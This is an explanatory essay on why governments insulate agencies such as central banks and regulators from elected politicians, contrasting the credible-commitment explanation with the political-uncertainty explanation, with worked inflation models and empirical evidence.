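# Why governments insulate agencies from politicians: credible commitment versus political uncertainty

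## What insulating an agency means

Most public bodies in a democracy work under elected politicians. A minister or president appoints and can dismiss the head of the body, proposes its budget and can often reverse its individual decisions. Central banks, competition authorities and many regulators of energy, telecoms and finance are partly exempt from this control. *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) defines such institutions as having specialised public authority of their own, without being elected by voters or directly managed by elected officials. Yet elected officials create them, and in doing so give up powers they could have kept.

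Politicians ordinarily delegate tasks to people who share their aims, and keep control over them rather than insulating them. This rule of thumb, called the ally principle, is a main theme of the research that Bendor, Glazer and Hammond surveyed in *Theories of Delegation* (2001). The usual models place everyone on a line from left to right and assume that each person wants policy as close as possible to their own point. If the candidates for a job differ only in where they stand, and all of them know what effect a policy will have, the politician picks the nearest one. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, adds the corollary that politicians grant an agency less discretion the more its aims conflict with theirs.

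The principle has exceptions. In *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, Jo (2010) modelled an agency as a boss and a subordinate. The subordinate sets a policy first. The boss can change it, but doing so takes time and effort, so the subordinate can move policy some distance from what the boss wants before the boss intervenes. If the legislature wants a policy of 0, the subordinate wants 5 and that distance is 2, a boss who also wants 0 tolerates a policy of 2. A boss who wants −2 tolerates a policy of 0, so the legislature does better with a boss who disagrees with it. The evidence from real legislatures is mixed. In Jo's review, one study of Congress found less delegation when the other party held the presidency, while a study of state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996 found no such link. Most of this work has no direct measure of what agencies want.

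Even a legislature that appoints an agency head who disagrees with it does so to get the policy it prefers, and it can appoint someone else the next year. A legislature that insulates the agency gives up some of that power.

### The devices

An agency is insulated when the law makes it harder than usual for elected politicians to direct it, replace its leaders or cut its funds. Insulation comes in degrees. American lawyers use "independent agency" more narrowly, for a body whose head the president may not remove without cause. This leaves out some surprising cases, such as the Federal Communications Commission, whose members have no such protection in statute (Selin 2013, *What Makes an Agency Independent?*).

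Long fixed terms are the simplest device. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve for 14 years, the longest terms in any federal agency. Their terms are staggered so that one ends every two years, which means a president can fill only two seats in a four-year term unless governors leave early.

A long term does little to protect an official whom the president can fire at will, so legislators often add for-cause protection, which allows removal only for stated faults such as neglect of duty. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had this protection. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired one of them, William Humphrey, because he wanted to choose his own commissioners. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that he could not fire a commissioner for political reasons. That precedent lasted until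 June 2026, when the Court allowed presidents to fire the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve, as PBS reported in *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

Legislators can also restrict whom a president appoints. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites, may have no more than three members from one party. All members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate must confirm the president's choices.

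Politicians can also influence an agency through its funding. Most American agencies depend on Congress for their money, and a hint that Congress might withhold it can change what an agency does. The Federal Reserve Board has its own revenue and is wholly exempt from the appropriations process.

Other rules protect the decisions themselves. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes a decision enforcing competition law, only the EU's courts or the governments and parliaments that can revise the treaty may reverse it. Germany's Federal Cartel Office lacks this protection in merger cases. When it opposed the merger of the carmaker Daimler-Benz with the aerospace firm MBB, the economics minister overruled it. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) considers this case exceptional but instructive.

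An agency can have strong protection for its people and weak protection for its decisions, or the other way round. Selin coded 50 legal features of 321 American agencies and bureaus and scored each body on both kinds of protection, using scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Federal Reserve Board scored 1.9 for its people and 3.8 for its decisions. The White House office that coordinates drug policy scored 0.3 for its people and −0.7 for its decisions.

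### Independence on paper and in practice

All these devices belong to formal independence, the insulation written into statutes. An agency may have more or less freedom than this in its daily work. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compare the two for 16 European regulators, judging practice by measures such as how often officials and politicians are in contact, how much politicians influence the budget and how partisan the appointments are. The German financial regulator BaFin and the Swedish competition authority acted more freely than their statutes suggest, while the Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator acted less freely.

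Across all 16 cases, each extra point of independence on paper went with 0.37 of a point in practice, with a standard error of 0.43. That is a weak relationship, but with so few cases the margin of error is wide enough to include both no relationship and a one-for-one relationship.

Part of the gap arises because no statute can foresee every situation, so officials and politicians work out between them what it leaves open. Agencies also tend to gain freedom as they age. Thatcher and Stone Sweet judge that the German Cartel Office became far more independent than its original legal position implied, even though the minister could overrule it. Publicity can also partly substitute for legal protection. *Market Reform and Controversial Regulatory Administration* (Christensen, Sitter and Sørensen, 2005) reports Kenneth Clarke's view of how the Bank of England became independent. Clarke, a Conservative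 finance minister, thought the decisive step was his decision to publish the minutes of his meetings with the Bank a month after they took place, because everyone could then see when he had overruled its advice. The Bank gained formal independence only in 1997, under his Labour successor.

An explanation of why governments insulate agencies still has to start with the statutes, because they are what politicians choose when they set up an agency. A theory of politicians' motives can correctly explain an agency's design without predicting how the agency later behaves.

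An agency may also need protection from people other than politicians. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, observes that the right structure depends on what the agency should be independent from. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argues that the designers of independent agencies often have capture in mind, meaning the domination of a regulator by the interests it regulates. Protecting an agency from one group can expose it to another. A regulator funded by fees from the firms it supervises no longer needs the treasury's money, but it has a reason to keep those firms content. Congress tried to protect the nuclear safety board from both the president and the industry, using the party cap to constrain the president and a ban on significant financial ties to the Energy Department's contractors to constrain the industry.

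### Why expertise is not enough

Politicians' lack of expertise explains why they delegate tasks such as running a power grid or testing a drug, but not why they would give up the right to step in afterwards. A minister can employ the best engineers and still keep the power to dismiss them.

Majone notes that politicians write very detailed tax laws when they want to, and that ministries and parliamentary committees routinely hire experts without making them independent. Christensen and colleagues argue that politicians have little to gain from meddling in technical details, so complexity alone gives them no reason to give up the power to intervene. According to Thatcher and Stone Sweet, politicians who delegate for expertise can keep plenty of controls to use later, but those who delegate to make a promise believable defeat their own purpose if they do.

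A better version of the expertise argument is that insulation may let experts use their knowledge without short-term political pressure, which Gersen describes as a standard account of why central banks are independent. But this makes the pressure the reason for insulation, so we still need to explain where it comes from and why politicians would want to block it. They may fear their own future temptations or the people who will replace them.

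### Two motives

According to the commitment explanation, governments insulate agencies to make their own promises believable. They face the problem of time inconsistency, in which a policy that is best when a government announces it is no longer best for that government when it has to carry it out. If the government hands the later decision to a body it cannot easily direct, people have more reason to rely on the promise.

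Before a company builds a water network, the government wants the investment and promises fair prices. Once the pipes are in the ground, nobody can move them, and because every voter pays a water bill, the government can win votes by holding prices below what the company needs to recover its costs. Expecting this, the company builds too little, or nothing. Majone regards an independent regulator as the solution. The best-known application of this reasoning is the independent central bank, where the promise is low inflation.

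In the political-uncertainty explanation, which the political scientist Terry Moe did much to develop, a coalition insulates an agency so that the coalition's policies will survive if a rival takes office. It may do this even if it trusts itself to keep those policies. It wants to prevent coalitional drift, a policy change caused by a change in the coalition in power rather than by officials straying from the policy.

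Suppose a party in favour of strict workplace safety wins a narrow majority. It could put inspections under its own minister. But if it expects to lose the next election, it may prefer a board whose members serve well beyond it, even though the board will sometimes defy the party's own minister too. The ally principle works poorly here, because an obedient inspectorate will obey the next minister just as readily.

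Real cases can involve both motives. Majone argues that democratic governments have weak credibility partly because no legislature can bind the next one. That concern is as much about what successors will do as about politicians' own temptation to break their commitments. Christensen and colleagues suggest that some politicians have a third motive for insulating agencies, to blur their responsibility for risky decisions.

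### Veto players and the value of insulation

Whatever a government's motive for insulating an agency, how much the insulation achieves depends on how easily the country can change its laws. A veto player is a person, party or chamber whose consent is needed to change the law. An American statute normally needs the consent of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. A British government with a solid majority in the House of Commons comes close to being the country's only veto player.

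Where there are many veto players, existing policy is hard to overturn even without an insulated agency, so investors and outgoing coalitions can rely on the law to last. Gilardi and Maggetti therefore treat veto players as a possible substitute for insulation. But most regulators rest on ordinary statutes, so veto players also protect the insulation itself. In Britain, Labour made the Bank of England independent almost overnight in 1997, without having promised it in its manifesto, and a later government with a similar majority could repeal the law about as quickly. Insulation is therefore hardest to secure for governments that face few veto players, although they have the most to gain from it.

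### What the motive predicts

If the motive is commitment, even a government certain of re-election has reason to insulate an agency, as long as its policy depends on what investors, lenders or wage bargainers believe. It should act before it needs their cooperation. It also has to restrict itself in ways that outsiders can check, since they won't be reassured by a regulator whom the minister can quietly dismiss.

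If political uncertainty is the motive, different governments should insulate agencies, and at different times. A coalition secure in power has little to fear from its rivals and should keep control, while one that expects defeat should insulate agencies before it loses the votes to do so. The latter has less need to impress outsiders and may fill the first board with its own people, on terms long enough to constrain the next government.

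The two motives also affect how long an agency is likely to last. If a regulator was created to reassure investors, a new government has some reason to keep it, because it will probably need the same investors. If an agency was created to frustrate the opposition, the opposition has no such reason to keep it after winning power. The agency survives if the new government lacks the votes to change the statute, but the government can still appoint its own people as seats fall vacant.

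## 1977 to the 1990s: insulation as a way for governments to bind themselves

The commitment explanation comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagined a flood plain where it would be better overall if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the government's best course is to spend money on dams and levees. Everyone knows this, so people build on the plain and the army's engineers then build the dams. The government could announce beforehand that it would not protect the houses, and if people believed it they would live elsewhere. But few would believe it, since a government would break its word rather than let a town flood. A law against building on the plain would keep people from building there without relying on that promise.

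The government in this example is sensible and looks ahead. At each date it does what is best from then on, given what people have already done. Kydland and Prescott call this a consistent policy. The best plan made at the start is different because it takes into account how later policy affects earlier decisions. Time inconsistency arises because, by the time the government decides about the dams, the houses are either there or not, and it has no reason to consider how its decision influenced the builders.

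Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, society gains most by letting every firm copy it. Few people propose this, because they see that inventors would stop inventing, so governments fix the length of a patent in advance. Kydland and Prescott thought economists had failed to notice that managing inflation and unemployment was the same kind of problem. They had themselves set out to show that optimal control, a mathematical technique for steering systems that change over time, could guide economic policy, and for a while they considered the inconsistency a minor difficulty. They eventually rejected the technique for this purpose because employers and investors, unlike a rocket, change course when they expect the people in control to change their minds.

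### Why a promise of low inflation fails

Kydland and Prescott sketched the inflation case in a few pages. Barro and Gordon (1981) turned it into a full theory in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, which they published as a journal article in 1983.

Employers and workers settle wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so employers hire more people and output rises. Expected inflation has no such effect, because wages already allow for it.

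Let π be actual inflation and y the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. In the simplest version, y equals π minus expected inflation. The government dislikes inflation and would like output to be k per cent above normal, so it tries to minimise

loss = π² + λ(y − k)²

where λ is the weight it gives to output. Barro and Gordon explain why a reasonable government might want more than normal output: taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below the level that would be best for society. The government in their model has the public's own preferences, so the trouble that follows doesn't come from selfish politicians.

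If the government promises zero inflation, people believe the promise and the government keeps it, then output is normal. With k = 4 and λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 4² = 8.

Now suppose that people believe the promise and set wages accordingly, and the government then reconsiders. Expected inflation is fixed at zero, so the government minimises π² + 0.5(π − 4)². The minimum is at π = 1.33, where output is 1.33% above normal and the loss is 5.33. Keeping the promise would give a loss of 8, so the government does better by breaking it.

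The public can do this calculation too. For any level of expected inflation, the government's best choice is

π = λ(expected π + k) / (1 + λ)

If people expect 1.33% inflation, the government will choose 1.78%. If they expect 1.78%, it will choose 1.93%. Expectations settle only at π = λk = 2, where the government no longer wants to exceed them. Because people now fully expect the inflation, output is back to normal and the loss is 4 + 8 = 12.

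| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government keeps a believed promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| The government breaks a believed promise | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| The public foresees the temptation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| A banker with λ = 0.1 decides | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 8.16 |

Without a way to bind itself, then, the government gets 2% inflation and no extra output. Choosing zero inflation when people expect 2% would make things worse, because output would fall 2% below normal and the loss would rise to 18.

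The argument depends on people forecasting policy well. If they simply extrapolated from past inflation, as older models assumed, a government could keep surprising them for some time. The argument also depends on k, because a government content with normal output has nothing to gain from surprise inflation, so its promise of zero inflation is believable without any special institution.

Governments also set policy year after year, and one that breaks a promise loses its reputation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, showed that the fear of this loss can partly replace a formal rule. With the numbers above, a government that cheats gains 2.67 this year. If people respond by expecting 2% inflation next year, the government loses 4. It will keep its promise if it gives next year's loss at least two-thirds as much weight as this year's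 gain. A government facing an election soon may well give it less weight than that. In Barro and Gordon's own example, the outcome lies between the ideal and the bad equilibrium, and it moves towards the bad one as policymakers care less about the future.

### A banker who disagrees with the government

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that the government appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does, and leave the decisions to that person. Kenneth Rogoff got the idea while working at the Federal Reserve, according to Levine, Stern and Trillas (2003), in *Independent Utility Regulators*.

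Suppose the banker's λ is 0.1. The banker is also tempted to surprise people, but much less strongly, and inflation settles at 0.1 × 4 = 0.4%. Society still judges the result by its own λ of 0.5, so its loss is 0.16 + 8 = 8.16. This is only slightly more than the loss under a kept promise and far less than 12.

A banker with the same preferences as the government would not have helped, because the result would have been the same 2%. The legislature in Jo's model also gained from a boss who disagreed with it, but there the disagreement offset a subordinate's drift, while in Rogoff's model it offsets what the government itself will want to do later.

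The drawback of this arrangement is that it protects output less from unexpected shocks. Suppose a jump in oil prices would, by itself, cut output by 3%. A government with λ = 0.5 would let inflation rise one point more than people had expected, which would limit the fall in output to 2%. The conservative banker would allow only 0.27 of a point, and output would fall by 2.73%. Employment therefore varies more than society would like when such shocks are large.

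For this reason Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight. In a world without shocks, the best choice would be a zealot who cares only about inflation, with a loss of 8. If shocks have a standard deviation of 2.3% of output, however, the average loss is about 13.8 when the government decides, 10.6 under the zealot and 10.4 under the banker with λ = 0.1. Society would do better with the government than with the λ = 0.1 banker only if the standard deviation of the shocks exceeded about 6.6%.

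A government could instead write a rule for inflation into law. Levine and colleagues think delegation is better, because nobody can list in advance every shock the rule should cover. The government would also have to revise the rule as economists learn more, and the public cannot easily tell an honest revision from a broken promise. A central banker with discretion can use the latest forecasts without appearing to break a promise each time.

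They also offer a second reading of the model, in which λ measures how independent the central bank is. If bankers are naturally very averse to inflation, complete independence brings λ close to zero, and every channel of political influence moves it back towards the government's own value. On this reading, a government chooses how much insulation to provide and may sensibly choose less than the maximum.

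### Utilities and trustees

The same temptation threatens investors in a water network, and it can be large. Suppose the network costs £100 million to build and £10 million a year to run, and investors want a return of 8%. Fair bills would bring in £18 million a year. But once the network is built, the company does better to stay open than to close as long as bills bring in more than £10 million a year. The government could therefore cap bills at £11 million without stopping the water supply. Customers would save £7 million a year, and investors would earn a return of 1%.

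Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller made this temptation central to their 1994 comparative study of telecoms regulation. It was a practical problem for European governments at the time. Gilardi (2007) recounts in *The Same, But Different* that only a few of them had private telecoms or electricity companies at the end of the 1980s, but barely a decade later they had sold most of their assets in these sectors. The buyers needed assurance about future prices. Would-be competitors also worried that governments would favour the former state monopolies, which remained powerful after privatisation.

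Levine and colleagues apply Rogoff's solution to utilities. Their counterpart to his conservative central banker is a regulator who gives investors' returns more weight than ministers would. Such a regulator's success is hard to judge from outside, because a regulator captured by the industry would also favour investors. Critics of a central bank can at least compare inflation with a target, but there is no agreed benchmark for utility prices across countries. This is partly why Levine and colleagues, writing in 2003, found few formal tests of independent regulators.

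Majone argued that the banks and the regulators are both trustees rather than agents. An agent carries out the wishes of the politicians who appointed it, and they instruct it, monitor it and replace it if it disobeys. A trustee receives the power itself and uses it for a stated purpose, even if the politicians who transferred it later prefer something else. Similarly, a parent who puts money in trust for a child's education cannot take it back to spend on something else.

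This is why insulated agencies fit badly into ordinary theories of delegation. Gilardi observes that politicians who have little control over an official beforehand normally make up for it with closer checks afterwards. A government that wants people to believe its commitments gives up both forms of control.

### Evidence from central banks

If the theory is right, countries with independent central banks should have lower inflation and no worse growth on average. Economists began testing this by scoring central bank laws on questions such as who appoints the governor and who has the final say over policy. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that inflation was higher and more variable where politicians controlled the bank. It found little sign that political control affected the level of growth, unemployment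 or real interest rates.

Alesina and Summers also found that central bank independence had little effect on how much growth and unemployment varied. This supports the case for independence but is awkward for Rogoff, whose model implies that conservative central bankers make employment less stable. With only 16 countries, though, Alesina and Summers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Meanwhile, governments were changing their laws. According to figures from the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation*, none of the 72 central banks covered in the 1980s had strong legal independence. By 2003, 28 of the 96 banks covered did. Independence seems to have contributed much more to the fall in inflation in emerging and developing economies than in rich ones. SUERF's policy brief *Long run inflation central bank independence matters* likewise reports larger long-run benefits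 in less developed countries whose central banks started with less credibility. This fits the theory, since a government that people already trust has less to gain from binding itself.

Recent studies follow many more countries through their reforms. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* used data on 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that reforms which increased independence made monetary policy more disciplined and more credible. *Why central bank independence matters*, a December 2025 post on the European Central Bank's blog, measures credibility by how closely inflation matches the bank's target. It finds that a legal reform of average size for the years 1990 to 2020 raises credibility by 6% after ten years. That improvement is real, but slow and modest given how much faith governments have placed in these laws. *Central Bank Independence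 and Monetary Policy Effectiveness in the Middle East*, by Gershenson, Akbal and colleagues (2026), also found that more independence went with lower inflation in the Middle East, Central Asia and the Caucasus, and that the link had grown stronger over time.

The scores are open to question. Eijffinger and de Haan report in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* that most legal indexes derive from one that Alex Cukierman and colleagues devised in 1992, yet the indexes give some of the same banks strikingly different scores.

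### Does the public's dislike of inflation explain the correlation?

A country whose voters hate inflation will tend to elect politicians with a low λ, who would keep inflation low even if they ran monetary policy themselves. The same voters may also like the idea of an independent central bank. Independence and low inflation would then occur together even though neither caused the other. Germany is the usual example, with its memory of the hyperinflation of 1923 and its independent Bundesbank.

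The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* gives weight to this objection, describing the early studies as having found, in a sense, the proximate reason for low inflation but not the ultimate one. It adds that some of them mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates, although a central bank that must defend a fixed rate behaves quite differently regardless of its statute. In *Central bank independence and inflation performance*, labour market structure, the exchange-rate regime and the central bank's regulatory duties also help explain why inflation differs between countries.

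One reply is to compare inflation in each country before and after a reform, since national attitudes formed over generations cannot easily explain a change in the decade that follows. But attitudes sometimes shift quickly. Voters who have just lived through very high inflation may demand both a new central bank law and lower inflation, and the comparison would then lead us to attribute to the law a fall in inflation that the voters' demands caused.

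Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, looked at central bank governors instead of laws. They used news coverage to decide which of the 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024 were politically motivated. They counted Raghuram Rajan's departure from the Reserve Bank of India in 2016, because earlier governors had routinely received extensions and Rajan left after a run of public attacks. They did not count the Swiss governor Philipp Hildebrand's resignation in 2012, which followed a scandal over his wife's currency purchase. They classed 38% of the changes as political, with 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies.

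Inflation was higher under the political appointees, even after accounting for each country's average and for worldwide swings. Professional forecasters also expected these governors to be softer on inflation. They predicted that an ordinary governor would raise interest rates by about 0.73 percentage points for each extra point of expected inflation, and a political appointee by about half a point. When inflation exceeded their forecasts by one point, they raised their inflation forecasts for the year ahead by 0.36 points under ordinary governors and 0.79 under political ones.

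After the appointments, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a time, which closely resembles what the theory predicts when a government breaks a promise that people believed. The longer-term result depended on whether the new governor was unorthodox, a term Bolhuis and colleagues use for governors who, for example, favour experimental tools or are willing to help finance the government. When a politically motivated change brought in an unorthodox governor, forecasters' long-term inflation expectations rose by between half a point and one point within two years, but their growth expectations did not rise. Long-term inflation expectations did not change after political changes that brought in an orthodox governor.

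This is better evidence than a comparison of statutes, because a country's dislike of inflation is unlikely to disappear in the month when a president picks a new governor. But a government that forces out a governor usually wants looser policy, and its other decisions, such as higher spending, may cause some of the later inflation. The researchers controlled for how the economy was doing beforehand, but they could not assign governors at random.

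They also found no link between the legal independence of a country's central bank and either the share of political appointments or the gap between expected inflation and the target. Jung and colleagues asked a different question, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with these. They trace what follows a change in the law across 155 countries, while Bolhuis and colleagues compare the average legal independence of central banks across 28. A new statute may help a country do better than it did before, even if we can't tell which of two countries has the freer central bank by comparing their statutes.

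Even firm proof that central bank independence lowers inflation would be little help in explaining why politicians granted it. A party that expects to lose power might make the central bank independent to restrain its free-spending rivals, and inflation would fall in that case too. The evidence establishes that independence can work as a commitment device, which the commitment explanation requires, but this is far from enough to confirm that explanation.

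### If the government can take independence back

Another objection is that delegation only moves the commitment problem, because the government that cannot be trusted with interest rates also appoints the banker and can change the banker's statute. Levine and colleagues call this the fundamental theoretical problem with Rogoff's solution, which assumes that a government unable to commit itself to an inflation rate can commit itself to a banker. If people suspect that the government will sack the banker once they have settled wages, they will still expect 2% inflation, as they did before delegation.

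The objection holds only if the government would gain more than it lost by revoking the banker's independence. With the λ = 0.1 banker in charge, people expect inflation of 0.4%. If the government then dismissed the banker and set inflation itself, it would choose 1.47%, and its loss would fall from 8.16 to 6.45, a gain of about 1.7. If the lost votes, lost time and trouble in the markets would outweigh that gain, the government will leave the banker alone, and people can safely expect it to.

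Insulation may even work better when overriding it is difficult but possible. Levine and colleagues report that Susanne Lohmann showed society can do better with an escape clause than under Rogoff's plain arrangement. Inflation stays at zero in ordinary times, and policymakers are free to respond after a very large shock.

Publicity makes it harder for a government to interfere with an insulated agency, as Clarke recognised when he published the minutes of his meetings with the Bank of England. Courts can make it harder still, as the American Supreme Court did in June 2026 when it let Lisa Cook stay at the Federal Reserve for the time being. The obstacle that political scientists have studied most is the number of people who must agree before the law can change.

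Keefer and Stasavage (2002), in *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments*, argued that an independent central bank makes a promise of low inflation believable only if the country has several veto players. They found that greater independence went with lower inflation only in countries with relatively strong checks and balances. They did not expect the same of a fixed exchange rate, which governments also use to make that promise believable. Anyone can see at once when a government abandons a fixed rate, so the rate depends less on other politicians to protect it.

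In a second article, *The limits of delegation* (2003), Keefer and Stasavage found that politicians were less likely to replace a central bank governor for political reasons where there were several veto players, and that the difference grew as those players' views moved further apart. This makes sense, because veto players who agree about everything protect a central bank no better than one alone. Gilardi cites a similar finding by Lohmann that Germany's Bundesbank was more responsive to political pressure when the country's veto players held similar views, and could therefore more plausibly threaten to change the law governing the bank.

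According to IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, reforms since 2016 have increased central banks' legal independence in 35 cases and reduced it in only 7, although there have been numerous reversals over the past two decades. Jung and colleagues found that reforms had more effect in countries that had never reversed an earlier one, as one would expect if people judge a law partly by how long the last one survived. In *Populism and central bank independence*, Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan associate populism with an erosion of legal independence but not with dismissals of governors, so populist governments may prefer to change the law. Other governments leave the law alone and wait for a vacancy, which they can fill with an ally.

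Levy and Spiller treated veto players as a substitute for an independent regulator of utilities. Gilardi asks why veto players shouldn't also substitute for an independent central bank, since whatever makes a promise to delegate believable ought to make other promises believable too. Part of the answer may be that veto players protect only what the law fixes. A finance minister who controls interest rates can cut them before an election without a vote in parliament, so a divided legislature does little to make a promise of low inflation believable until a statute gives control of rates to somebody else. A utility's prices may already have that protection if the formula for setting them is in legislation, but not if ministers can change the formula by decree.

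## 1989 to 1994: insulation as protection against rivals

Political scientists came to study insulation through agencies that looked badly designed. Several American regulators created in the early 1970s worked under rigid deadlines and slow procedures that few managers would have chosen. Terry Moe argued in a 1989 chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, that the people who demanded these agencies had often wanted them that way. He wrote that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," as quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the chapter.

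De Figueiredo explains in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001) that Moe was arguing against scholars of public administration who wanted government agencies to copy private firms. A firm that builds a factory owns it and can keep competitors from running it, but a coalition that creates an agency has no such right. If its rivals win the next election, they take over the agency without paying for it and can lawfully redirect or weaken it.

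The coalition knows this when it drafts the law, so it may prefer an agency that nobody can easily steer. But the rules that will later obstruct its rivals also obstruct the coalition itself from the first day.

In the workplace-safety example, suppose an inspectorate under ministers would prevent 1,000 serious injuries a year when the party governs and 200 when its rivals do. An insulated board with slow procedures would prevent 700 whoever governs. If the party expects to be in office half the time, the inspectorate will average 600, so the party prefers the board, even though the board would prevent fewer injuries whenever the party is in power. The two designs break even if the party expects to govern five-eighths of the time, and a party that expects to govern more than that should keep control.

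In Moe's account, most of the demand for insulation comes from interest groups such as unions and environmental organisations. Moe thinks legislators care little about controlling agencies themselves, because serious oversight takes time that they can spend better elsewhere, and a legislator known to have influence over an agency will be lobbied by both sides whenever it decides anything. Instead, they value being able to intervene for particular constituents. Murray Horn, whose theory Moe describes in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), adds that groups offer campaign money and other support in return for laws, and offer less for a law that the next legislature can undo. Legislators can therefore get more support for a law by insulating the agency.

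Presidents prefer agencies they can direct from the centre rather than insulated ones, because the public holds them responsible for the whole government. *Presidents and the Politics of Structure* (Moe and Wilson, 1994) gave presidents a larger place in the theory.

### How to build an agency that rivals cannot steer

Long terms and for-cause protection keep an agency's leaders in place. Most of the devices on Moe's list work even if the leaders change.

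The coalition can write a detailed mandate. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year. An official who disliked that target could not quietly choose a weaker one. But a detailed mandate also prevents a sympathetic official from adjusting a target that turns out to be wrong. The EPA and Congress postponed the 1975 deadline more than once.

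Fixed procedures have a similar effect. If an agency must publish a proposal, take comments, hold hearings and compile a written record before it issues a rule, its supporters wait longer for the rule, but a hostile successor must go through the same steps to repeal it.

The coalition can also fill the agency with professionals and limit the number of political appointees. Doctors, engineers and lawyers have their own standards and careers, and tend to resist politicians who interfere with their work. Moe adds that an interest group cannot watch officials closely, and professionals are easier to predict because of their training. Since this second reason for hiring them has nothing to do with elections, a professional staff is weak evidence that the agency's creators feared their rivals.

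Winners also oppose formal provisions for political oversight, and they try to place the agency in a part of the government that is sympathetic to them. Congress put the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, inside the Labor Department, where unions could expect officials to listen to them. This protects the agency only partially, because each president chooses the labour secretary.

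Finally, the coalition can give the courts a larger role. Federal judges have life tenure, so they stay in office when the government changes. A group that can sue the agency for neglecting its mandate can keep enforcing that mandate after the group's political allies have lost office.

### Agencies that their opponents helped to design

The winners usually need some of their opponents' votes to pass the law, and the opponents ask for an agency that works poorly or that politicians can easily influence. According to Moe, they want political control over appointments, formal rights to give evidence and appeal, and a requirement that the agency justify its decisions with supposedly objective assessments of their consequences, all of which give them chances to delay the agency's work.

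The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress created in 1972, has features that suit each side. Its five members received seven-year terms and for-cause protection, which shielded the agency from the president. It also had to send its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time, which made it harder for a president to cut them unnoticed. But before writing a safety standard of its own, the Commission normally had to invite outside bodies to offer to write one, which slowed it down and gave industry a chance to influence the standard. Moe described the agency's structure as "a means of political attack and defense".

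The CPSC does not fit every item on his list. Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against government regulation, complains that Congress gave the agency broad authority and vast discretion. The agency's creators relied more on protecting the commissioners than on telling them exactly what to do.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has nearly the reverse design. President Nixon set it up in 1970 from existing offices, under a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at will. Environmental groups therefore sought protection in the statutes the EPA enforces, through deadlines, detailed requirements and a right for citizens to sue. Later presidents added their own controls, including White House review of major rules. Moe called the result a confounding mixture of congressional and presidential bureaucracy. He also found that unions had secured provisions to force OSHA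 to act, while business had secured the division of OSHA's work among several bodies.

Moe gives three causes of poor agency design, which complicates the claim that winners deliberately accept inefficiency: the winners' fear of the future, the losers' demands and the president's wish for control. Only the winners' fear is a motive for insulation. A long rulemaking procedure may be meant to stop a future government from repealing the rules or to stop the agency from making them. We can't tell which from the statute alone, so we need to know who asked for the procedure and preferably what they said about it at the time.

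### Controlling officials and binding successors

In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, published the same year, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained many of the same procedures as protection against a different danger, that officials would depart from the law. They asked how the coalition that passes a law, which they call the enacting coalition, can prevent this.

When officials depart from what politicians agreed, a new law often can't correct them, even if the same politicians are still in office. Suppose the House of Representatives wants a pollution policy of strictness 10, the Senate wants 6 and the president wants 2, and they agree on 6. If officials enforce 8, the House prefers that to the agreement and will block any bill to restore 6. If officials enforce 12, all three want to rein them in, but the House will accept nothing below 8, which is as close to its ideal as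 12 is. In both cases a new law can't restore the original agreement, so politicians prefer to constrain officials beforehand. McCubbins and colleagues make this argument with two dimensions of policy rather than one.

Procedures are one way to do this. An agency that must announce its plans early cannot present politicians with a finished decision, and the affected groups have time to alert their allies in Congress. Procedures can also favour some groups over others. A drug company must prove that its product is safe before selling it, whereas with many industrial chemicals the regulator had to prove that the product was dangerous. This burden of proof gave chemical makers an advantage over environmentalists in every later dispute, although Congress had not decided any of those disputes.

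McCubbins and colleagues say that the coalition that passes a law "stacks the deck" by giving the groups it favours a strong position in the agency's procedures, so that officials face pressures similar to those Congress faced when it passed the law. They describe the resulting policy as running on "autopilot", since it changes as those groups' wishes change without Congress having to legislate again.

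Their main example is clean air policy. After the 1970 law, the EPA decided that states with very clean air could let it worsen to the national standard. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and in 1972 a federal court told the EPA to reject state plans that allowed clean air to deteriorate significantly. The EPA issued new rules in 1974. Congress argued about them for years, then in 1977 passed a law whose details differed little from the EPA's rules. McCubbins and colleagues conclude that Congress could not restore the old policy because the House preferred the one that resulted from the court's decision.

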